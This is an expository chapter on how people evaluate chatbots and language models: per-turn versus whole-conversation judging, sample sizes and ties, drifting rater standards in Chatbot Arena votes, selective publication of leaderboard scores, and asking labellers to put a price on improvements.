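Evaluators can judge each reply in a conversation as it arrives or the whole conversation at the end. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tried both, with one chatbot at a time and with two side by side. Their chatbots had no RLHF and were far weaker than current models, but the study is still useful because the researchers kept the chatbots fixed and varied the method. They found that the best method depended on how the chatbots differed.

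### Three contrasts

All four chatbots came from Facebook. The reference model, BlenderBot3B, has 2.7 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Its developers trained it on Reddit posts and then fine-tuned it on purpose-built dialogues. They also made every reply at least 20 tokens long, a token being a word or part of a word. Each of the other chatbots differed from it in one main respect:

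- in the length contrast, the same model had no minimum reply length
- in the size contrast, the rival had only 90 million parameters
- in the fine-tuning contrast, the rival had the same number of parameters but had learned only from Reddit posts

Crowdworkers played an assigned character and chatted until each side had spoken six times. In the pairwise per-turn method, the worker saw two replies after each message, one from each model, and had to choose between them. The chosen reply became part of the conversation, so the history soon mixed the two models' replies. This probably made it harder to notice one model repeating or contradicting itself.

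In the pairwise per-conversation method, a worker read two finished conversations and chose the speaker they would rather talk to for a long time. A cheaper variant used self-chats, in which each model talked to itself. In the pairwise comparisons, workers also judged which model was more human and which was more interesting. In the two single-model methods, a worker chatted with one model, marked each reply as engaging or not, and rated the model from 1 to 5 at the end.

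Comparing one pair of models on one question took an average of 5.73 hours of workers' time with the pairwise per-turn method and 6.03 hours with the pairwise per-conversation method. Single-model rating took 4.39 hours per model and covered both single-model methods and all three questions. Rating all four chatbots this way therefore took about 18 hours, while asking all three questions about all three pairs took about 52 hours with per-turn comparisons.

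### No method won throughout

The table shows how often each method favoured BlenderBot3B on the preference question. For the single-model methods, Smith and colleagues repeatedly drew a rating for each model and counted how often BlenderBot3B's rating was higher.

| Method | Length | Size | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, per turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Pairwise, per conversation | 77% | 56% | 70% |
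| Pairwise, self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Single-model, per turn | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Single-model, per conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

On length, the pairwise methods gave 74% to 77% with human conversations and 82% with self-chats, while the single-model methods gave 55% to 58%. On fine-tuning, pairwise per-turn judging gave 93% and the other four methods gave 64% to 71%. The researchers suggest that people easily notice a reply that makes no sense while they are in the conversation, especially when it appears beside a sensible one, but are more likely to miss it when reading the whole conversation later.

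The scoring method accounts for part of that 93%. The researchers ignored the first turn and counted whichever model won more of the remaining turns as the winner of the conversation. This enlarges any steady lead. If a model had a 67% chance of winning each of five independent turns, it would win the majority in about 80% of conversations. A plain count of all turns gives BlenderBot3B 80% on fine-tuning, still the highest figure in that column, but by 9 points instead of 22.

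On size, the single-model methods did slightly better, with 59% and 60% against 49% to 56% for the others. This is weak evidence for preferring them, because chance could explain the whole ordering. The researchers collected an average of 324 ratings for each per-conversation comparison, which gives a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points. They collected only 68 end-of-conversation ratings per model, which gives roughly 5 points, and the per-turn comparisons came from about 40 conversations each, which gives roughly 8. Chance is much less likely to explain the large gaps on length and fine-tuning.

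Judging each turn also shows where in a conversation a model does well. BlenderBot3B won only 26% of first turns against the smaller model, apparently because it was less likely to answer "Hi!" with a greeting. End-of-conversation ratings depended more on later replies, so they could fail to reflect an awkward opening. A developer needs per-turn results to learn whether users will give up after one bad reply, but needs people to judge whole conversations to detect repetition over a long exchange.

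### A sensitive method can be wrong

Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot3B to be better in every contrast and treated a higher win rate for it as a better result. This tests a method's sensitivity (how readily it separates two models) but not its validity (whether it separates them for a good reason). The length contrast shows why the two can differ.

Workers who talked to one model at a time found 70% of BlenderBot3B's replies engaging, against 71% for the version with no minimum length. But when workers read two conversations side by side, 77% preferred BlenderBot3B, which gives longer replies. Longer replies may be better in ways people notice only when they see a shorter one next to them. This explanation has some support, since workers who saw one model at a time found 44% of BlenderBot3B's replies interesting, against 35% of the other version's. But length may also just be the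 easiest difference to see when two conversations are side by side.

The workers' written reasons don't settle whether the longer replies were better. Those who chose the longer reply often used words like "information" and "detailed", those who chose the shorter one used "simple" and "direct", and both preferences are reasonable. A rule that always picked the longer reply would have scored close to 100% on this contrast and beaten every method in the table without measuring quality. A better test would need outside evidence, such as whether people choose to talk to the model with longer replies again. Length also biases overall judgements of models newer than BlenderBot.

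### Scores that depend on the day

The single-model scores also varied greatly from day to day, perhaps because the mix of available workers changed. Smith and colleagues therefore ran the single-model evaluations of all four chatbots at the same time. Pairwise comparisons are less affected, because a lenient worker is lenient towards both chatbots.

Suppose a developer had people rate the old version of a model in March and the update in June, and the acceptability rate rose from 80% to 82%. If quality follows a normal curve, a drop of 0.07 standard deviations in the raters' threshold would produce the whole rise, even if the model had not changed. Collecting more ratings in June would not rule out this explanation. To do that, the same pool of people has to rate both versions in the same period, in random order. Raters' standards can also drift over much longer periods, as votes on unchanged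 models in Chatbot Arena suggest.

### How many judgements an update needs

Even with a fixed pool of raters, small improvements take many judgements to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a standard approximation for pairwise comparisons. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it becomes

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × δ²)

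Here n is the number of decisive comparisons (those with a winner), and δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a true win rate of 55% (δ = 0.05) takes about 780 decisive comparisons, and halving δ quadruples n.

To compare this with acceptability ratings, we need a way to convert one measure into the other. Assume that the quality of each version's answers follows a normal curve with a variance of 1, and that the update moves the whole curve up while the threshold stays put. An acceptability rate of 80% puts the average answer 0.842 standard deviations above the threshold, and a rate of 82% puts it 0.915 above. The update has therefore raised quality by about 0.074. If the qualities of the two answers in a comparison are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of √2, and the chance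 that the update's answer is better is

Φ(0.074 / √2) ≈ 52.1%

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve below a given point. Detecting this win rate takes about 4,500 comparisons. Detecting the same improvement through acceptability takes

2.80² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 0.02² ≈ 6,000

ratings for each version. The comparisons require people to read 9,000 answers and the ratings 12,000, so the saving is real but not enormous. Much of the cost of the ratings comes from reducing quality to a yes or no. If people could report quality exactly on a fine scale, about 2,900 ratings per version would be enough, although the evidence on how people use rating scales makes that unlikely.

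These figures also assume that each judgement is independent and that judges make no errors. Random errors would push the win rate closer to 50% and raise the number of comparisons needed. The conversion fails altogether for an update like the one in the 100-answer example, which improved many answers slightly and ruined a few.

Most published evaluations are much smaller. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers that used people to evaluate long generated texts. None used a power calculation to choose its sample size, and the median sample was 170. If all 170 were decisive comparisons of two models, the study would have 80% power only to detect a win rate of about 61% or more. *HAL* (2026), which tested whether tuning had made a model sound more human, used 326 comparisons. Even if every one had compared the same two models, the study would have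 had 80% power only to detect a win rate of about 58% or more.

An inconclusive result from a sample like this is therefore poor evidence that an update changed nothing. Lee looked at 34 pairs of models in Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes per pair. Six pairs had win rates within 10 points of 50%, and the median pair among those six needed about 500 votes for 90% power. A developer who finds a 51% win rate in 500 comparisons should report that the true rate could plausibly be from about 47% to 55%, which includes a small regression and a useful gain.

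### Shared prompts and repeated annotators

The calculation above treated the two answers in a comparison as independent, but both versions usually answer the same prompt. Some prompts are hard for both, so the quality of their answers will be correlated, which makes an improvement easier to detect. With a correlation of 0.5, the same improvement would produce a win rate of 52.9% and take about 2,300 comparisons to detect. If the developer analyses acceptability ratings in pairs, the number required also falls, from 6,000 per version to about 4,300.

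For larger comparisons, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a statistical model that treats each question as a random effect. This separates a question's difficulty from the differences between the language models that answered it. The statistical model can also group related questions, which is necessary when a test set contains several versions of the same task.

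A developer with a fixed budget will usually learn more from new prompts than from extra votes on old ones. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) reports an experiment in which people chose between a model's reply and a human-written one at 23 points in a dialogue. The share preferring the model's reply ranged from 5% to 68% across those turns. With thousands more votes on the same 23 turns, the developer could measure opinion about them very precisely but would still learn little about how the model would do in another dialogue.

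Repeated annotators cause a similar problem. If one person strongly prefers informal answers, 20 judgements from that person contain less information than one judgement from each of 20 people. When each annotator makes m judgements and the correlation between them is r, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 judgements each and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, which raises the number of comparisons from 780 to about 1,500. Lee corrected the Chatbot Arena results for correlation within prompts and found almost no effect, but almost every prompt appeared only once for a given pair of models, so there was little such correlation to correct for. The correction also doesn't account for people who voted many times. Smith and colleagues limited the problem by allowing each worker only one conversation per pair of models and question, or one per model in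 the single-model evaluations.

### What a tie means

Workers in the 2022 study had to pick a winner in every comparison. Many newer evaluations allow ties, and how often people use them varies widely. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to pairs of models drawn from a set of 28. Each message went to both models, and participants judged the two conversations at the end. Unlike the per-turn method used with BlenderBot, this keeps the models' replies separate. However, a follow-up question prompted by one model's reply also goes to the other, where it may fit less well.

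Participants called a tie in 10% of judgements about the overall winner, but in 65% of judgements about trust, ethics and safety. Most ordinary conversations probably gave them little evidence about safety. Tie rates for the overall winner also varied by age, from 9.7% among participants aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual set of human comparisons, the tie rate for overall quality was 2% in Hindi and 33.5% in Urdu. The annotators also differed between the two languages, so the higher rate may not mean that the models were more evenly matched in Urdu.

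A tie on one prompt does not show that two models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes and found that draws were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Two models of very different ability can both name the capital of France. Still, ties carry some information about the models. Lee found a median tie rate of 21.1% for closely matched Arena pairs, compared with 11.4% for all well-sampled pairs.

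Ties increase the number of comparisons a developer needs. If 40% of comparisons end in a tie, getting 780 decisive ones takes about 1,300 in total. For small differences, counting ties as half a win requires about the same total, because it pulls the win rate towards 50% and the lower variance of half-votes only partly offsets this. Lee estimates that counting ties as halves requires more comparisons than this, apparently because the estimate uses the formula for all-or-nothing votes.

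### A blinded check from 2026

How a developer counts ties can change whether people or LLM judges seem to favour an update more. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, tuned a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. The reward came from written criteria, an overall score from a language model, and programs that checked explicit requirements such as length. The reward used no human preferences, so asking people to compare the results was a useful test of whether the gains mattered to them.

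Three people compared the original and tuned models' answers to 150 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. Four LLM judges compared the same pairs. The table gives the majority verdicts, with wins counted for the tuned model.

| | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wins, ties and losses | 76, 61, 13 | 95, 35, 20 |
| Wins as a share of all pairs | 50.7% | 63.3% |
| Win rate, with ties as half | 71.0% | 75.0% |
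| Win rate, without ties | 85.4% | 82.6% |

People called far more ties than the LLM judges did. The tuned model does slightly better with the LLM judges if ties count as half a win, and slightly better with people if ties are excluded. Quoting only its share of wins would misleadingly suggest that people were much less impressed than the LLM judges, because people also preferred the original model less often.

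Ties also meant different things for people and LLM judges. People could press a button to say that the answers were comparable or that neither was clearly better. As with GPT-3.5 in the Alpaca experiment, each LLM judge saw the answers in both orders, and Weng and colleagues recorded a tie if its two verdicts conflicted. If the judge picked a winner in one order and called a tie in the other, they recorded a win or a loss, even though the case was doubtful.

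An earlier experiment shows the effect of removing the tie option for people. *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025) compared a preference-tuned dialogue model with GPT-4o. The LLM judge could call ties and gave the tuned model about 40% wins, while people had no tie option on the individual criteria and gave it more than 70% overall. The researchers attribute part of the gap to the missing option but also take it as a sign that people clearly saw the benefits of tuning. That second conclusion is hard to support from these numbers, because a model with 40% wins, 40% ties and 20% losses would win 67% of comparisons if ties were excluded, with no change in anyone's opinion. People also judged only 77 dialogues, while the LLM judge covered the whole test set.

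Weng and colleagues describe their human check as small and not statistically powered. The direction of the result is still clear for these prompts and annotators, since 76 wins against 13 losses would be extremely unlikely if people had no preference between the models. A more serious limitation is that the three annotators were non-experts whom the researchers recruited internally. Their individual tie rates ranged from 34% to 47%, and three other people might have drawn the line between a slight preference and a tie quite differently.

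## Votes on unchanged models in Chatbot Arena

The best evidence that raters' standards drift over months, and not only from day to day, comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people have compared anonymous language models since April 2023. Some models on the site did not change for months, so researchers could check whether votes on them changed. Voters rejected both answers increasingly often, but in 2024 they preferred the stronger model as consistently at the end of the period as at the start.

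### Four buttons

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any question and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, the two are tied or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built the site, which has since become a company. It became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena, according to *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Blind voting still works in much the same way, according to Arena's help page *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026.

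Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. But voters need a standard to choose "both are bad", which LMArena describes as the vote for two responses that "aren't up to your standards". This option distinguishes two useless answers from two excellent ones, though both pairs may be equally well matched.

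Arena rating code quoted in *Human level representation?*, a forum thread started by the user ehalit, gives each model half a win for either a tie or a "both are bad" vote. A leaderboard built this way can't show whether voters found the answers good enough.

Even when voters pick a winner, their choice is an imperfect guide to quality. Jung and colleagues studied 135,634 votes from 2025 and found that people picked a winner in 79% of battles that consisted only of a greeting. When two LLM judges agreed that only one answer to a maths problem was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time. Length and formatting also sway votes.

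### Same models, harsher verdicts

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, kept only the battles between "frozen" models from the site's public voting record. These models were either dated versions that companies had promised not to change, such as gpt-4-0613, or models with fixed, published weights. The researchers excluded names like gemini-pro, which could point to a newer model without notice. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast from May 2023 to August 2024.

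They apply the threshold model described earlier to pairs of answers. If qA and qB are the perceived qualities of the two answers and r is the threshold, the voter rejects both when

max(qA, qB) < r

Whether the pair passes therefore depends on the better answer. With the models held fixed, voters can reject more pairs because r rises or because they notice more flaws, which lowers qA and qB. Chen and colleagues describe both changes as voters becoming pickier. Rejections can also rise for reasons unrelated to the voters' standards, such as harder questions or a change in how the site runs the models.

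The main analysis compares each pair of models only with itself at other times, so new models cannot produce a trend by arriving. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), from an average of 17.1%. However, voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and half of the votes were on pairs judged over about two months or less. The long trend therefore combines many short, overlapping ones. Among the few pairs judged over at least six months, the share rose more slowly, by 1.10 points a month.

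Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The rejection rate rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The later votes came 5.3 months after the earlier ones on average, so the rate rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month. This is close to the main estimate and can be seen without a regression.

The relative verdicts stayed steady in 2024. The stronger model won about 66.5% of decisive votes, and that share changed by 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13), while rejections rose by 1.91 points a month. The share of ties hardly moved, so the extra rejections came from votes that would otherwise have gone to one of the answers.

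If voters had become careless, the stronger model's share of votes would have drifted towards 50% instead of staying stable. It did fall by as much as 9.4 points during 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of early models. The evidence that voters' comparisons stayed steady is therefore strong for 2024 but much weaker for 2023.

### Testing other explanations

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on many subsets of the votes and with many adjustments. The table gives a selection.

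| Analysis | Rise in "both are bad" (points per month) |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for language, code, maths and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy English prompts, one turn only | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Models whose answer length stayed stable | 1.16 |
| Between any two changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair | 2.30 |
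| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

A change in prompts is the most serious rival explanation, because the prompts certainly did change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Russian grew from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 8.8% a year later, and that maths and coding also became more common. But rejections rose in each of the seven most common languages, from 1.52 points a month in Japanese to 3.75 in Korean. Adjusting for the kind of prompt made little difference to the rise.

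The adjustment is crude, though, because the voting record contains no prompt text, only labels such as "problem solving" or "domain knowledge". These labels and other prompt features explain about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. Someone who has watched a model solve one puzzle may bring a harder one next time, and the two could have identical labels. Easy English prompts leave less room for questions to get harder, and the rise on those prompts is 1.30 points a month, about three quarters of the main estimate. This suggests that harder questions may explain part of the rise but probably not most of it.

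A frozen model can also behave differently if the site changes its hidden instructions or its limit on answer length. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in answer lengths, and only 8 of 40 models passed a strict test of stability. Answers from Llama 3 70B grew about 5.9% longer each month, although its weights never changed. Pairs of stable models still show a rise of 1.16 points a month. This is lower than the main estimate, but these pairs also come from a different mix of models and dates.

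The voting page's code changed 56 times in the period. Rejections rose between changes as well, so the rise can't be explained by a single redesign that made the "both are bad" button more prominent, which would have caused one jump and then a level rate. The estimated rise is 1.03 points a month if every change starts a new period and 2.61 if only the eleven largest do, so the direction is much more certain than the speed.

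Individual voters became harsher over time, which a shift from early enthusiasts to later sceptics would not explain. Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voters for at least a month and compared each voter's later votes with their earlier ones. Rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. They rose by 2.30 when the same voter judged the same pair again more than a month later, although this estimate rests on only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68.

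These "voters" are network addresses, so an office or university may look like one person, and one person who votes from home and from work may look like two. This weakens the evidence on individuals, since the people behind an address can change. It also makes the result for newcomers less certain. By August 2024, a first recorded vote was 11.6 points more likely to reject the same pair than a first recorded vote in May 2023, but some of these newcomers must have been regular users on a new connection. Regular users were harsher, as votes in the same month from addresses with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 points more likely to be rejections. That difference is too small to explain the 11.6-point rise, so genuine newcomers probably arrived with higher standards.

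### A standard that follows experience

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book. According to the theory, people judge something against an internal reference point formed by their experience of similar things. As the things they experience get better, the reference point rises, and something that hasn't changed seems worse. Here the relevant experience would be of AI models in general, including models used outside Arena.

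Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would have a win rate of about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all battles in May 2023 and in 20.6% in August 2024. Voters' standards seem to have risen about as fast as the models improved.

The theory describes a slow shift rather than a reaction to the last thing a person saw. Arena can be used to test this because the site chooses which models a voter sees. Seeing a stronger model in one battle did not make the voter's next verdict harsher. In Stewart and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the preceding tone did affect the next judgement. But those tones followed one another within seconds, whereas an Arena voter may return days later with an unrelated question.

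The absence of a short-term effect fits adaptation-level theory but does not confirm it. The average strength of Arena's models rose almost linearly over time (correlation 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily in those months would fit the votes equally well, such as more demanding uses of AI at work. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which some people use strong models and others use weak ones before everyone rates the same saved answers. Using answers with known flaws could also show whether people have raised their standards or become better at spotting mistakes.

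It is also unclear whether standards have kept rising since August 2024. An increase of 21 points a year cannot continue for long, because the share cannot exceed 100%. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a four-day evaluation held at a conference and online, 129 of 1,291 valid votes, or 10%, were "both are bad". The models, voters and questions all differed from those in 2024, so the lower figure is not evidence that people had become easier to please. A fair comparison would need at least one model that people had judged in both periods, as *RSI Arena* had with NVIDIA Instruct across its own two rounds of voting.

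### Correcting for the drift

Suppose a developer has people rate the old version of a model in January and its update in April. Three months at 1.71 points a month adds about five points of apparent failure, even if the update is identical to the old version. A frozen reference model, rated in both months, gives an estimate of how much the standard has moved:

corrected change = (update in April − old version in January) − (reference in April − reference in January)

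The table shows the calculation for two possible updates, using the share of answers that raters reject.

| | January | April | Raw change | Corrected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference | 18% | 23% | +5 | 0 |
| Old version, then an identical update | 20% | 25% | +5 | 0 |
| Old version, then a better update | 20% | 21% | +1 | −4 |

Without the reference, the developer would think that the identical update was a serious regression and that the better update had made the model slightly worse.

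Chen and colleagues tested this correction on 18 frozen models with many votes. Rejections had risen significantly for 17 of them, so anyone tracking the models one at a time would have concluded that nearly all were getting worse. For each model, they estimated each month's change from pairs without that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month, which would leave an error of about 0.6 points over three months instead of 4.2.

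The correction removes any change that affects all models alike, whatever its cause, so it would also remove the effect of questions becoming harder for every model. This makes it more useful to a developer, but its success is not evidence that voters, rather than prompts, caused the change.

A reference works best when it fails about as often as the models it is used to correct. If quality follows a normal curve, a rise in the threshold for acceptable quality that increases one model's failure rate from 20% to 25% would increase a better model's rate only from 5% to 7%. Subtracting five points from the better model's 7% would leave 2%, making it look far too good. In the Arena data, the trend was similar for the strongest and weakest thirds of pairs, at 1.75 and 1.63 points a month. But their average rejection rates were also fairly close, at 14.5% and 20.4%, so the similar trends do not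 show that simple subtraction would work for a model that rarely fails.

The five-point figure is also approximate because Arena's voters judged two answers at once. If two equally good models failed independently, a joint rejection rate of 17.1% would mean that each answer failed about 41% of the time (0.41 × 0.41 ≈ 0.17). A five-point increase in the joint rate would then raise each answer's failure rate by about six points, to 47%. If the two models always failed on the same questions, each model's failure rate would rise from 17% to 22%. The drift is similar in both cases, but the failure rates are very different. People who see only one answer may also judge it by a different standard, as the Alpaca experiment suggests.

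When the old version is still available, rating it again in April alongside the update is better than using a separate reference. With 1,000 independent ratings per model in each period and failure rates near 20%, the direct comparison has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Correcting with a separate reference raises the standard error to about 2.5 points, because it combines four uncertain rates instead of two. A separate reference is more useful when the old version is gone or a developer wants a consistent record over many updates. Chen and colleagues suggest that saved prompts and answers would be a stricter reference than a frozen model, which still receives new questions.

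Some of the drift may be worth keeping in the results. If people now need more from an assistant, the 25% failure rate in April correctly measures their experience, even though the model has not changed. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the raw rate as well as the corrected one.

### Choosing the best of many scores

Relative votes are steadier, but a company can still get a misleading result by choosing which votes to publish. Singh and colleagues found that a few companies had tested many unreleased variants on Arena under code names and did not have to reveal the scores of those they dropped. Meta tested 27 such variants before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Both sides of the dispute that followed had a commercial interest in it, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies.

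The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Singh and colleagues showed the noise by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores gave no reason to think the copies differed. This is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise.

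How much a provider gains by picking its highest-scoring variant depends on the number of votes. The confidence intervals for the two copies extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of roughly 11. With that error, the highest score among 27 equally good variants will be about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high on average. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. Chance alone would produce that gain if each score had a standard error of about 5, which is plausible for that many votes.

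Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation in which testing ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points. Arena objected that the simulation's spread between variants was arbitrary. Part of any such gain would also be real, because testing several variants helps a company find a better one, so only the part due to luck inflates the published score.

Arena first responded publicly by stressing that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this misses the main point, since companies could still pick the highest scorer without disclosing the rest. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows several private variants, but marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes are a sound remedy because the winner's earlier luck does not affect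 them. A developer choosing among versions of an update can likewise pick the winner with one set of judgements and measure its improvement with another.

New votes do not help if a model has learned the tastes and habits of Arena's users. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on a set of difficult Arena prompts. The copy trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9%, but scored slightly lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test (65.9%, compared with 66.5%). Arena pointed out that a language model judged those comparisons, so the experiment does not establish how much human votes would have changed. It still suggests that a model can gain a lot on one kind of prompt without improving elsewhere.

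The companies also had unequal opportunities to collect such data. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Arena says it shows new and leading models more often to improve users' experience, and that it reweights the votes to keep scores unbiased. But reweighting cannot make up for missing votes, so models that appear less often still have less certain scores. Their developers also receive fewer conversations to learn from.

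Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation, removing one of four models while the mix of tasks was changing produced a different ranking. Retirement also removes the frozen models needed to measure drift. Arena's 2026 policy lets it retire a model when a newer one in the same series arrives, which could remove the old version just when a developer needs to compare it with the update.

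The two versions' leaderboard scores are a poor substitute for direct votes between them. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that a single score per model gives the wrong odds when closely related models meet on Arena, though this error hardly affects the overall ranking. The evidence on successive versions comes from only 17 pairs, and the cause is uncertain. One possible cause is that related models tend to do well or badly on the same prompts, which a single score per model does not account for.

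## Asking annotators how much an improvement is worth

A vote in Chatbot Arena records which answer someone preferred but not how much better it was. Economists call this ordinal information. Cardinal information also includes the size of each difference, so one improvement can be worth five times as much as another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that ordinal judgements cannot reliably identify the better of two models, no matter how many a developer collects. They propose asking labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one.

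### Two small wins against one large one

Their illustration compares two models on three prompts.

| Difference between the answers | Better model | Value of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Model B makes a dangerous medical error | A | 100 |
| Model B has better spelling | B | 0.2 |
| Model B has better style | B | 0.2 |

Model B wins two prompts out of three, a win rate of 67%. But model A is ahead by 99.6 when we count the sizes of the differences, so a developer who relied on the win rate would release the model that gives dangerous advice. The win rate was also misleading, on a smaller scale, in the 100-answer example, because 70 slight improvements outnumbered ten failures.

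Whitfill and Slocum prove by contradiction that no way of counting the votes can always pick the better model from comparisons alone. Suppose such a method existed and were applied to two models whose answers differ on only two prompts, with model 1 better on the first and model 2 better on the second. Two developers could agree about both comparisons but weigh the prompts differently.

| | Value of model 1's lead on prompt 1 | Value of model 2's lead on prompt 2 | Better model overall |
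|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Second developer | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |

Both developers give the same answer to every comparison, so the method receives identical data from them and must return the same model for both. That model is wrong for one of them, which contradicts the assumption that the method always succeeds. Repeating the comparisons would not help, because the developers would still give the same answers as each other.

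The proof shows that comparisons cannot guarantee the right choice, but it does not show that they usually lead to the wrong one. It also assumes a trade-off. If training could produce a model that gave the better answer to both prompts, comparisons would be enough to find it. In practice, training does make trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a tuning run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell. A developer choosing between two finished versions faces a trade-off whenever neither gives the better answer to every prompt.

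In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) reach a similar conclusion without relying on a catastrophic error. They treat a language model as a set of skills learned before tuning, and tuning as learning which skill to use for which query. A model that cannot tell three queries apart has to use the same skill for all of them. Suppose one skill produces answers worth 1, 1 and 0, and another produces answers worth 0.9 each time. The first skill wins two of the three comparisons, but the second is worth more in total, 2.7 against 2. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any starting model and any tuning method, there are answer values for which the tuned model falls far short of the best achievable model, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The possible shortfall grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of skills. This is also a worst-case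 result, and it gives little indication of the loss a developer should typically expect.

### Why Bradley–Terry scores do not supply the missing weights

The gap between two Bradley–Terry scores reflects how consistently people choose one answer over the other, and Whitfill and Slocum object that consistency does not measure importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice, so the formula gives both improvements about the same gap. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, so the reward model has to use similar pairs to infer how often people would choose each answer.

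As in the 100-answer example, the harm depends on how easily people notice trivial differences. If people chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with the values in the medical example, a lead of 0.2 would win only 55% of the time, while a lead of 100 would win practically always. Model A's win rate would be (100 + 45 + 45) / 3, or about 63%, so counting wins would pick the right model. Counting wins picks the wrong model in the medical example because people notice a spelling mistake almost every time, even though it hardly matters.

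Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much information inconsistent choices can carry. They study users who disagree with one another. Each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with a parameter β that sets how decisive users are. If each user makes one comparison, then even the best method can, in the worst case, fall short of the highest achievable average value by a factor of

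β/2 × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

When β is 1, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 only 73% of the time. The factor is 1.08, so at most about 8% of the value is lost. When β is 5, the user picks the better answer 99.3% of the time, but the factor rises to 2.53, so the method may achieve as little as 39% of the best possible value. More careful labellers therefore make it easier to tell which answer is better, but their choices reveal less about how much better it is.

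### Putting a price on a better answer

In Whitfill and Slocum's protocol, a labeller sees two answers to a prompt, puts the preferred one on top and enters the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Money is useful here because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, at least for small sums, whereas an answer rated 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1. For some labels, the researchers replaced money with a reference improvement worth 1, and the other improvements were valued relative to it.

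Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, supplied more than 25,000 judgements on answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They reported that naming an amount made each judgement take roughly 6% to 10% longer. This is only their impression, but if it is right, 25,000 judgements with an amount take about as long as 27,000 ordinary ones.

The labellers said what they would pay but never actually paid. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments were not very different. They also divide each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation, so someone who doubles every price doesn't distort the results. Uneven exaggeration still would, for instance if people name a large sum for a safety fix because it seems the proper thing to say. Dividing by the standard deviation also assumes that each labeller received an equally important mix of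 prompts.

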